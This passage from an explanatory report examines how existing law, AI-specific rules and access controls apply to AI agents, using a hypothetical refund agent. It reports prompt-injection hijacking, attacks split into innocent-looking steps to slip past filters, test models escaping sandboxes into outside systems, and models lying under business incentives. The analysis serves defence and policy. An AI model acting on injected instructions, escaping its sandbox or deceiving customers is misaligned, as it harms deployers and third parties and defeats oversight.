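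The act also lets a person undo some of their own mistakes, such as a mistyped quantity, if the other side's electronic agent gave them no chance to correct it. It has no equivalent rule for an agent's mistakes, so the parties have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake and fraud, which is often adequate. For example, if a customer used a forged board resolution to get a shop's agent to give away a games console, the shop could probably recover the console or its value, provided it knew who the customer was.

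### Where existing law is harder to apply

Moffatt knew whom to sue, and Air Canada could afford to pay. The break-ins during model developers' tests also fit the argument fairly well, even though nobody intended them, because OpenAI and Anthropic are identifiable and well funded, they kept records of what their agents did, and a regulator could write to them. Existing law is much less effective when one of these conditions is missing.

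The fraudster who uses an agent to send the retailer 50 false claims a day is committing ordinary fraud, but the retailer has to find out who is behind it. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud. Of the agent sessions Arkose classified as legitimate, 97.7% carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose has an interest in alarming figures, but if this one is even roughly right, the retailer can't pick out the fraudster's agent by its lack of identification, because most honest customers' agents lack it too. A new offence of committing fraud with an agent would not help the retailer identify the fraudster.

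Harm can also go undetected when the deployer is well known. Suppose a retailer with $500 million in annual sales keeps about $1.1 million a year by having its agent refuse 50 valid claims a day. The maximum fine, 10% of sales, would be $50 million, which would make the practice unprofitable even if the chance of being caught were only about 2%. If the likely fine were $2 million, the chance would have to be about 55%. Private claims add little deterrence. Moffatt, for example, waited about 15 months from the flights for a ruling worth C$812.

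Even a customer who complains needs evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, but a customer dealing with a refund agent sees only its messages, not the records it looked up or the tool calls it made. The deployer may not have a usable record either. In Arkose's February 2026 survey of 300 business leaders, which Stojan also cites, only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

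Without a log, an investigator may also be unable to prove intent, and many crimes require a guilty state of mind. A retailer that tells its agent to lie to customers to avoid paying them may be committing fraud. Dishonesty is harder to prove if the retailer only gave the agent a business objective, although such an objective alone led some models to lie in the experiment on conflicting incentives. Computer misuse offences raise a similar difficulty, since they usually depend on what a person knew or intended. The CMA could still act against the retailer, because consumer law does not generally require proof that a business meant to mislead.

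Existing law may also put responsibility on a party that cannot fix the problem. A retailer can restrict its agent's tools, but it cannot retrain the underlying model to resist injected instructions. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

### Whether guidance and enforcement can close the gaps

Regulators do not claim that existing law settles everything. In its call for evidence, the ICO acknowledges that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges associated with agentic AI" (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The ICO thinks organisations will also have to improve their governance and technology. According to Stan, it also thinks current training practices make it hard for model developers to comply with data protection law, and it is raising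 this with ministers. The UK government has also acknowledged that advances in AI may test how the rules on data work in practice. Neely, who had argued that existing law covers most harms, called the ICO's announcement a fair correction and now considers it an open question whether that law works well enough at the speed these systems operate.

Agents are developing quickly by a regulator's standards. In January 2026 the ICO described many uses of agents as unproven or still in development. Nine months later it was asking developers about agents that had entered other companies' systems.

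Supporters of existing law can reply that most of these are problems of evidence and enforcement, which regulators can address without a new statute. The GDPR already requires a controller to be able to show that it complies, so a retailer that kept no logs would struggle to defend itself before the ICO. Several of the 30 points on which the ICO sought evidence concern records, including logs that identify the agent alongside each action and reveal tampering, and audit trails that show whose data an agent used. If the statutory code adopts such measures, a retailer will know in advance which records to keep.

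Regulators also do not need to wait for complaints. The CMA could send a refund agent a few hundred test claims, much as inspectors make test purchases in shops, and see which it refused. An agent will answer test claims at any hour and at little cost, so this may be easier than checking a large team of clerks. More frequent checks would raise the chance of catching a retailer that refuses valid claims, so even modest fines would be a better deterrent.

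This reply is convincing for a retailer that regulators can find and whose customers have rights it must respect. It is weaker where the law imposes no suitable duty, because guidance can only explain duties that already exist. The ICO's code, for example, will concern personal data, so it would not help a warehouse owner if an agent deleted stock records that name nobody. The owner would have to rely on contract terms or sue for negligence.

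## The case that rules for generated content and finished products miss what agents do

Data protection law may not help the warehouse owner whose stock records an agent deleted, but the owner might expect help from laws written for AI. Critics of those laws argue that most of them regulate the wrong thing. Some deal with the text and pictures that AI systems generate, while others treat a system as a product that a supplier finishes and then sells. An agent can comply with both kinds of law and still use a valid key to do damage in somebody else's software.

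### Labels on generated content

After chatbots and image generators became popular, lawmakers in the EU, China and California wrote rules for what such systems produce, mostly requirements to label it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, compare AI rules across six regimes and judge that China's rules cover generated output most completely. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) is the narrowest of the laws discussed below.

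| Law | What triggers the duty | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A system that deals directly with people, generates text, images, audio or video, or reads people's emotions or biometric traits | Telling people about the AI; marking generated material so that software can detect it; disclosing deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 (2 December for marking by systems already on the market) |
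| China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Offering generated content to the public in mainland China | Lawful, good-quality training data; content in line with official values; a security assessment before release for services that could sway public opinion | Since 15 August 2023 |
| China's labelling measures | Generated text, images, audio or video online | A visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata | Since 1 September 2025 |
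| California's AI Transparency Act | A publicly available generative system with more than a million monthly users | A free detection tool; hidden marks, and an optional visible one, in images, video and audio | Start date of 2 August 2026, after an amendment delayed it |

If a retailer in the EU uses the refund agent, the agent's supplier must design it so that customers learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The emails it writes need a machine-readable mark. In China, its messages might need a visible label too. The 2023 Chinese measures add checks on the model's training data and on what it writes. But they cover services offered to the public, so an agent that only processed refund forms in the back office might not be covered.

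California's marking duty doesn't cover text, so a plain refund email needs no mark under it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reads the law more broadly and warns that documents, code and messages an agent produces for a user may need labels. A cautious company might label them anyway.

None of these labels affects the payment. In the cracked kettle example, the agent makes four tool calls, and the customer reads the output of only one, the email. If the agent sent the $60 to the wrong person, the email would still carry the correct label.

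Labels have some use against misuse. A customer who knows that software refused the claim may ask for a person sooner. If a fraudster sends the retailer a generated picture of a cracked kettle, the file should contain a mark that the retailer can look for. Limits on the refund agent's permissions could not provide that check. The check fails if the fraudster removes the mark, uses an open model that never adds one, or breaks a real kettle and photographs it.

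In April 2026 China also introduced rules, effective from 15 July, for AI that imitates people. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that two popular apps switched off their custom agents before the rules took effect. But the rules target sustained emotional interaction and exclude customer-service bots and workplace assistants, so they would have no effect on an agent that pays refunds.

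### Sorting systems by their purpose

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine how the parts of the EU AI Act beyond Article 50 apply to agents. They argue that the Act rests on assumptions that hold for most earlier AI systems: a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company involved has a distinct role. These assumptions fit agents less well. For example, a retailer can connect its refund agent to a new database without the agent's supplier ever knowing.

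Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify because it is a certain type of regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also qualify because its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services such as credit. Customer service isn't on the list, so the refund agent is not high-risk.

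If the retailer also had the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing creditworthiness, which is on the list, and would become high-risk even with the same model and records. If the retailer instead gave the agent a secret key to its entire payment account, the agent's classification would not change, although a hijacker could do far more harm.

There is a reasonable case for sorting agents by purpose, since a wrongly refused loan usually matters more than a wrongly refused refund, and a supplier can record an agent's purpose once, whereas its access may change every week. But although purpose is a reasonable guide to how much an agent's ordinary mistakes will hurt people, it is a poor guide to what somebody could do by misusing the agent.

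A few of the Act's rules, including Article 50, apply to the refund agent anyway. Another, Article 5, bans deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. If a retailer told its agent to lie about refunds, a $60 loss would probably be too small to count as significant. The case would be less clear if the retailer deceived thousands of people, because the ban also covers harm to groups.

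### Duties on suppliers and deployers

Gardhouse and colleagues concentrate on agents that are high-risk and also contain one of the most powerful models. The Act imposes the most requirements on these agents. Their criticisms would therefore apply to a retailer's agent only if it took on something like the instalment decisions.

Article 9 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to look for risks throughout the system's life and reduce them, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The duty covers only risks that the supplier can address through design, development or technical information for the deployer. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the article arguably misses harms that emerge when an agent meets people and software its supplier did not anticipate. This objection is now weaker for the most common kinds of misuse, because after the incidents of 2025 and 2026 a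 supplier could hardly call prompt injection or a manipulative customer unforeseeable.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy can only be measured against a right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent allocating scarce housing assistance, where no single decision is clearly correct. Accuracy is easier to measure for refunds, because a policy usually determines who should get one. A supplier could therefore report the share of test claims its agent decided correctly.

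The cybersecurity part requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses. That description fits a stranger who plants instructions in an email, but it is harder to apply to a customer who talks the agent into an undeserved refund, because the retailer invited customers to talk to it. The Article's examples of attacks also concern tampering with data, models or individual inputs. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this leaves out cases where somebody exploits an agent to carry out a plan over time.

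Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. The Article does not limit which tools or keys the deployer may give an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues find this light burden concerning, because the deployer has perhaps the greatest ability to control an agent once it is in use. Suppliers could make the burden heavier through their instructions, without any change to the Act. If the instructions specified a restricted key, a retailer that used its secret key would be in breach.

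The same researchers argue that model developers have far more leverage over deliberate misuse than deployers do, because developers decide who gets a capable model and when. This is true of a state-backed hacking group, which will ignore any duties placed on deployers. When the risk is that strangers might hijack a retailer's agent, the key the retailer chooses to give the agent probably matters more.

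### Harm from a series of ordinary steps

Many safeguards work by refusing a single harmful request. If someone asks a chatbot how to make an illegal weapon, a filter can recognise the question and block the reply. But an agent can do harm through steps that each look harmless. Gardhouse and colleagues imagine a hijacked financial adviser that gives sensible answers in each conversation but, over months, steers its user by stressing some facts and leaving out others.

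A faster version could happen at the retailer if it let the refund agent update customer accounts. An injected email might lead the agent to look up a customer's record, replace the email address on it and then send a password link to the new address. The agent does each of these things for honest customers every day, but together they would give a stranger control of the account. A filter could pass all three tool calls if it examined each one separately, but comparing them could reveal that the password link was sent within a minute of the email address being changed, much as banks look for suspicious patterns in card payments.

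The adviser and the stolen account are hypothetical, but attackers have used this method. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the group using Claude Code split its attacks into small tasks that looked innocent out of context. Gardhouse and colleagues establish a weakness in the rules but do not show how often safeguards fail in this way.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models that may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that spreads through the many products built on them. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, though the developer can contest it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

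The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Most large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed.

The Code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must test a model as people will use it, including inside an agent with tools. Before release, they compare the results with risk levels they defined in advance and leave a safety margin for what their tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, they must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

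One of the safeguards is staged access, in which the developer first gives a powerful model to a limited group and lets more people use it only when there is evidence that this is safe. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this more promising against agent misuse than filters, because it can keep the most capable models away from attackers for a time. But it gives the developer no control over what customers build once they have access, and the Code offers little guidance on safeguards for that stage. Staged access also does nothing about models that anyone can already download.

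The Code therefore addresses a national hacking campaign better than it addresses a retailer's losses. Refund fraud is not one of the four risks and is unlikely to count as systemic. Another duty does help the retailer's supplier. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on the model a "good understanding" of what it can and can't do. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this requirement is vague enough for a developer to offer only general caveats. A supplier choosing a model for a refund agent would want specifics, such as how often the model gives way to a persistent customer.

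### Scoring the law layer by layer

In a book posted as a preprint in October 2026, Darapaneni and colleagues tried to locate the gap more precisely. They divided an AI system into eight layers, from the data behind it to the consequences of its actions, and scored six regimes on each layer: the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, China's rules, American federal and state law, the voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard.

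A score of 0 means no provision covers a layer. A 1 means the regime covers it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance, a 2 means a general duty covers it, and a 3 means a specific, enforceable duty targets it.

| Layer | In the refund agent | EU AI Act | Average of six regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | What the model learned from | 3 | 2.3 |
| Retrieval | The order record it looks up | 1 | 1.2 |
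| Model | The language model | 3 | 2.3 |
| Output | The email to the customer | 2 | 1.7 |
| Memory | Stored notes on past claims | 1 | 1.0 |
| Agent | Choosing tool calls, handing work to other agents | 0 | 0.3 |
| Action | The refund itself | 1 | 0.8 |
| Feedback | What later changes because of past refunds | 2 | 1.7 |

The first four layers average 1.9 and the last four average 1.0. Darapaneni and colleagues found that none of the six regimes imposes a duty of per-action authorisation, which means checking permission each time an agent acts instead of once at setup. The EU Act requires that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, but a stop button is of little use for a $60 payment that takes a second.

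Darapaneni and colleagues describe the scores as their own reading of the law rather than a measurement, and they give a short reason for each score so that others can revise it. Some scores look wrong. Under their definition, voluntary guidance should score 1, but they give the voluntary NIST framework a 3 for both model and output. They give American law a 0 for the agent layer even though section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software agents form contracts. They also give China a 0, although its government published a policy on agents in May 2026.

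These corrections make little difference to the overall pattern. Without the two voluntary standards, the other four regimes average 1.8 on the first four layers and 0.8 on the last four. If China and the United States each scored 1 for the agent layer, that layer's average would rise to about 0.7, still the lowest of the eight. The averages deserve less weight than the pattern, because scoring a specific duty at exactly three times a piece of guidance is arbitrary.

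The EU column covers only the AI Act, so other European laws may still apply where the score is low. A customer with a broken kettle can rely on consumer law, and one whose address the agent changed can rely on the GDPR. The missing duty matters most when someone outside these relationships suffers the loss, as the warehouse owner did. It also matters when compensation comes too late to help much. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that books a test after overlooking a note that the patient declines further testing.

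### How far the EU Act stretches

Defenders of the Act can point out that its drafters considered actions. Its definition of an "AI system" includes systems whose decisions can influence "physical or virtual environments", and a decision to pay a refund changes the retailer's virtual environment. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also mentions agents among the tools that contain general-purpose models, and the Act covers the developers of those models.

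This determines whether the Act covers an agent, but not which duties apply. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the Act has no separate legal category for agents. A company's duties depend on its role and on the system's purpose, functions and risk class, whether or not the system is an agent. The refund agent easily meets the definition, but Articles 9, 15 and 26 still don't apply to it.

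The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are a better reply. They would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its supplier explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A supplier that advertised an agent for "any office task", with sorting job applications as an example, could not avoid the high-risk classification by adding a disclaimer in small print.

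If the final guidelines keep this approach, many general-purpose agents will fall into the high-risk class. Gardhouse and colleagues, who criticise much of the Act, welcome the clarity. An agent sold only for refunds would stay outside that class, however much access its credentials gave it, because its supplier has narrowed its purpose in line with the guidelines.

Nobody has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies need were not ready. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the eight listed areas to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. Critics and defenders of Articles 9, 15 and 26 are therefore predicting how untried provisions will work. The people writing the standards could use the extra time to address long sequences of tool calls.

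### The test of European enforcement

The rules for model developers are further along. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from them, evaluate their models, restrict or recall a model in the EU, and impose fines. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

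The Commission thinks this is enough. Asked about calls to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more money, expertise and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a weakness in restricting a model's sale, because the developer can say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He suggests that regulators clarify what else they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has solved a safety problem.

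The first test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into outside systems during testing. At the end of July, two days before its new powers began, the Commission was already in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October it sent formal requests for information. The two companies had volunteered documents earlier, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, the requests to developers cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One security question is whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

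On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

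The companies' most likely defence is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exclusion covers the incidents, but Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on this. He describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment a company releases something, which makes it awkward to apply to a model that caused harm before release.

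The Commission has several possible answers. It told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", although the developers wrongly believed their tests were closed off. A company would find the exclusion harder to claim if it had already released the version it was testing.

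An earlier incident suggests the Commission takes a broad view. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. If so, at least the duty to report incidents already applies to some testing.

Even a clear win for the Commission would not answer most of the critics' argument. These cases involve agents that went beyond what their developers intended, and the rules in question bind model developers. The cases wouldn't establish what a retailer or its supplier must do to stop someone from misusing a refund agent.

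### China's policy for agents

China has gone further than the EU in writing policy specifically for agents. On 8 May 2026, three government bodies issued joint guidelines, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. An official says in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that agents' autonomy and high permissions have brought risks such as privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. These are close to the risks that critics say content rules miss.

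The Chinese guidelines, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it may make alone. Users should keep the final say, and agents should not exceed what users have authorised. A rule like this could require a customer's own agent to ask the customer before accepting $40 for a cracked $60 kettle.

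The guidelines also sort agents by setting and potential impact. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and can require filings, tests and recalls. For everyday office work and entertainment, the guidelines rely mainly on self-assessment and industry rules. A refund agent would probably fall into the second group, so this scheme, like the EU's, might require little of the retailer.

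Much of the document directs officials to "study" or "explore" measures, and it promotes agents as well as restraining them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) counts 19 areas where the government wants agents used. The document is better evidence of where Chinese regulation is heading than of what a company must do today. The government followed it in September with version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discusses.

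In November, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and 17 other organisations launched a voluntary pact whose eight measures include trust systems, security defences and user protection, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). A research institute under the industry ministry led the effort.

The ministry itself issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026) reports that the notice calls for risk assessments and tighter management of how agents use permissions and carry out tasks. It also encourages app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. The notice comes closest of all the Chinese measures to regulating what an agent does in other people's software, but it covers only agents on consumer devices, so a retailer's refund agent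 running on a company server would fall outside it.

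## The case for limiting what an agent can reach

Whatever AI laws require, the retailer can decide which systems its refund agent may enter and what it may do there. Many security specialists see this as the best protection against misuse. They would put ordinary software between the agent and the systems it calls, and have that software refuse any request outside the agent's job, whoever prompted it. Governments can recommend such controls in guidance or require them of their suppliers.

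The argument for limiting what an agent can reach is that the model can't be relied on to follow its instructions. A retailer can write "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions, but a persistent customer or an email containing malicious instructions may lead the model to ignore the rule. A separate program that blocks any refund above $100 can't be persuaded in this way, because it checks only the amount and doesn't process messages.

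Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) report in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that companies including Microsoft and Cisco now build products on this premise. They also describe a weakness in the alternative, which is to rely on the model to interpret the rules. A2AS, a security framework, partly does this, and its designers acknowledge that the model may misread the rules or comply only in part.

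The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likewise favors blocking a tool over telling the agent not to use it. IMDA accepts that fixed rules work poorly for some risks. For example, a rule can check how much a kettle cost but not whether it arrived cracked.

### A separate identity for each agent

Suppose the retailer runs three agents, for refunds, deliveries and marketing, and gives them all the same key. The payment processor can't tell which agent is requesting a refund. A thief who copies the key from the marketing agent can issue refunds with it, and the retailer can't cancel the key without stopping all three agents.

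The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that each agent have its own keys or certificates. The agent's program signs each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. The agencies also recommend that each organisation keep a list of its agents, refuse access to any agent or key not on it, and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. The list would be internal, unlike the public registers that some reformers want.

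IMDA would tie each identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that the organisation knows who is accountable. It also wants a record of whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Keeping track of these identities may take a lot of work. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, put the ratio of machine identities to human ones in businesses at more than 80 to 1, although the machine identities include automated workflows and other software as well as AI agents.

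A signature shows which program sent a request, but not why. If instructions planted in an email lead the refund agent to pay a stranger, the agent's program still signs the request.

### How OAuth passes on limited authority

An agent also needs permissions, and it often gets them through OAuth, a standard that lets someone give a program limited access to an account without revealing a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, relies on it. For the refund agent, OAuth could work like this:

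1. A finance manager signs in to an authorisation server, the software that issues credentials, and approves the agent's access to orders and refunds.
2. The server issues an access token, a signed piece of text that identifies the agent and lists the permitted actions, called scopes. The token also has an expiry time, perhaps 15 minutes away.
3. The agent's program attaches the token to each tool call.
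4. The order database or payment processor checks the signature, the expiry time and the scopes, then carries out the request or refuses it.
5. When the token expires, the program asks for a new one. If the manager has withdrawn approval, the server refuses.

The manager passes on only part of their own authority. IMDA's rule of thumb is that nobody should be able to give an agent more permission than they have themselves. For example, an employee who may refund up to $200 could not set up an agent that refunds $500.

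Short-lived tokens mainly help against theft. A stolen secret key works until somebody notices and cancels it, while a stolen token works for at most 15 minutes. In that time, a program issuing one $60 refund a second could still pay out $54,000. A short life doesn't help if an attacker hijacks the agent, because the agent's program will keep renewing its token. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a stricter version called just-in-time access, in which the agent receives a permission only when a task needs it and loses it when the task ends. For example, the refund agent might be unable to issue a refund until it had found an order that qualified.

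Scopes can also be too coarse. A typical scope is a fixed label, such as "write refunds", that cannot include details like "up to $60 on this order". An OAuth extension published in 2023 can express such details, but it works only if both the authorisation server and the service support it.

### The refund agent's permissions

If the retailer applied least privilege to the refund agent, the result might look like this:

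| System | What the agent may do | Conditions | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Read an order and mark it as refunded | The order belongs to the customer who is complaining; the payment processor has confirmed the refund | Read other customers' orders, change prices, delete records |
| Payment processor | Issue refunds | At most $100 each and $5,000 a day; never more than the customer paid; only to the original card | Make payouts, change bank details |
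| Email service | Read complaints and reply | Replies go only to the address on the order | Write to mailing lists or new addresses |
| Customer accounts | Read a name and email address | The customer has an open complaint | Change an address, send a password link |
| The agent's own controls | Nothing | None | Change its permissions, limits or logs |

The condition on orders deals with the confused deputy. The agent works for thousands of customers, so it needs access to all their orders, but while it handles one complaint it can see only the records that customer has a right to see. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of what happens without such a condition. An employee asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up" the firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee has no right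 to delete them.

These permissions would also prevent the hypothetical account theft by injected email, because the agent could not change an address or send a password link. The drawback is that a customer who mentions a new email address while complaining about a kettle has to update it elsewhere.

The refund agent is an easy case because its supplier can list nearly everything it needs to do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable". An assistant that handles "any office task" might need the calendar today and the payroll system tomorrow. Its deployer can grant broad access in advance, which defeats the purpose of limiting access, or approve each extension as it comes up,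 which takes someone's time.

### Checking each action

Permissions that were right at setup can become dangerous later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support desk whose agent sorts tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without reviewing what it can reach, and grants it broad access at startup. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on earlier permission checks and calls sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves to the neighbouring billing and refund agents and uses them to take data and manipulate payments.

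Per-action authorisation would have interrupted this attack, because each call to an account function would have needed a fresh decision. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype of such a check. It intercepts a tool call before it takes effect and reduces it to three facts: who is acting, what they want to do and what they want to do it to. It then permits or blocks the call by comparing these facts with written rules, without involving the model in the decision. It also blocks the call if no rule applies or the check itself fails.

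Each check took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements on one machine. The refund agent makes about four tool calls per complaint, so checking them would add at most 40 seconds to a day with 1,000 complaints. The delay is therefore a poor reason not to check. However, the prototype only simulated verifying credentials, and its designers were still connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents.

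Joshi and colleagues also want rules to attach duties to permissions. An agent might be allowed to install software provided it then notifies the head of security, and an alert would go out if it missed the deadline. A retailer could let its agent refund a customer for the third time in a month, but only if the agent tells the fraud team.

Such a check can use only the facts available to it. For the cracked kettle, it could confirm what the customer paid, when the parcel arrived and that nobody has refunded the order, but a fraudster who bought a kettle and lied about the crack would still pass it.

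### What a limit saves and what it costs

Permission to issue refunds doesn't by itself limit how many an agent can issue. If all 1,000 of the day's claims were false and the agent granted them, the retailer would lose $60,000. A hijacked agent could do more damage because it doesn't have to wait for customers to ask. At one refund a second, it could return 86,400 payments of $60 in a day, or about $5.2 million. A retailer with $500 million in annual sales takes that many $60 orders in roughly four days. The attacker would keep little of the money, since it would go back to the original cards, but the retailer would have to recover it from thousands of customers.

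With the limits in the table, the agent can't lose more than $5,000 a day, whether the cause is a hijacker, a persuasive customer or a faulty memory. The daily limit provides most of the protection, because each of those 86,400 refunds of $60 would fall under the $100 cap.

These limits also delay refunds to honest customers. Suppose all 1,000 claims are valid, and 900 are for less than $100 and average $45, while the other 100 average $195. A clerk has to handle the 100 larger claims. The agent can pay 111 of the smaller ones before it reaches its $5,000 limit, and the remaining 789 also go to a clerk. The customer with the cracked kettle, whose claim is well below the cap, has about a one in eight chance of an immediate refund. At three minutes each, the 889 claims that need a clerk would take about 44 hours of work a day.

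| Limits | Most the agent can lose in a day | Valid claims that wait for a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 if it only answers claims; about $5.2 million if hijacked | 0 of 1,000 |
| $100 a refund, $5,000 a day | $5,000 | 889 of 1,000 |
| $100 a refund, $45,000 a day | $45,000 | 100 of 1,000 |

For a retailer of this size, a $5,000 daily limit would cancel most of the benefit of the agent. It would suit a shop with a tenth of the traffic, where the smaller claims would come to about $4,050 a day and only ten customers would have to wait. A low limit also lets an attacker make other customers wait, since 50 false claims of $100 would use it up early in the day.

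The larger retailer could combine the $45,000 total with a rate limit of $4,000 an hour and an alarm. If most claims arrived over 12 hours of the day, the smaller claims would come to about $3,400 an hour, so few honest customers would notice the limit. If somebody answered the alarm and switched off the agent, an attack would stop at $4,000. Otherwise it would reach $45,000 in just over 11 hours.

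The retailer also has to put the limits where the agent can't avoid them. Stripe's documentation doesn't describe a daily total among the settings for restricted keys, so the retailer would need another program to hold the key, add up the day's refunds and pass on only those within the limits. If the agent could reach the key, a hijacker could issue refunds without going through that program.

Ceilings are easier to set when a company knows roughly what it will spend. In one of IMDA's case studies, the data privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above that. Refunds are harder to cap because they vary more, and they rise when customers most need them, such as after a faulty batch of kettles.

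Neither the cap nor the daily total would stop a fraudster who files 50 false claims a day, or a retailer that tells its agent to refuse valid claims.

### Keeping systems apart

Limits on one agent don't help much if an attacker can move to another, as in the support desk example. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. High-risk agents should run in their own isolated environments, and agents should not be able to alter the logs.

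The retailer could split its refund agent in two. One agent would read the customer's email and fill in a form with an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. The other would receive only the form and make the payment. IMDA recommends structured messages of this kind over free text, because they leave less room for unintended instructions to pass between agents. The form would have no field for an instruction such as "send the customer database to this address", but a false claim of damage would still fit.

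Separation can also keep information from an agent that doesn't need it. Terminal 3's payroll agent never receives salaries or bank account numbers. It works with reference codes, and the secure hardware does the calculations, so an attacker who hijacked the agent could not make it reveal that data.

But agents are often useful because they can see a lot. IMDA also describes Stability Solutions, a company that gives its internal agents access to as much information as possible so they can, for example, warn engineers when a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. For an agent that talks to outsiders, the company prepared a restricted set of data and had employees vet incoming messages. The internal agents remain a tempting target, but the company accepts that risk because they are useful.

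### Logs that lead back to a person

A useful log entry for the kettle refund would record the order, the customer, the $60 the refund agent paid, the rule that allowed the payment, and the date the finance manager granted the agent its authority. The prototype from Joshi and colleagues records a digital fingerprint of the rules in force at the time, so an investigator can later establish which version applied. They acknowledge that someone could still alter their log without being detected.

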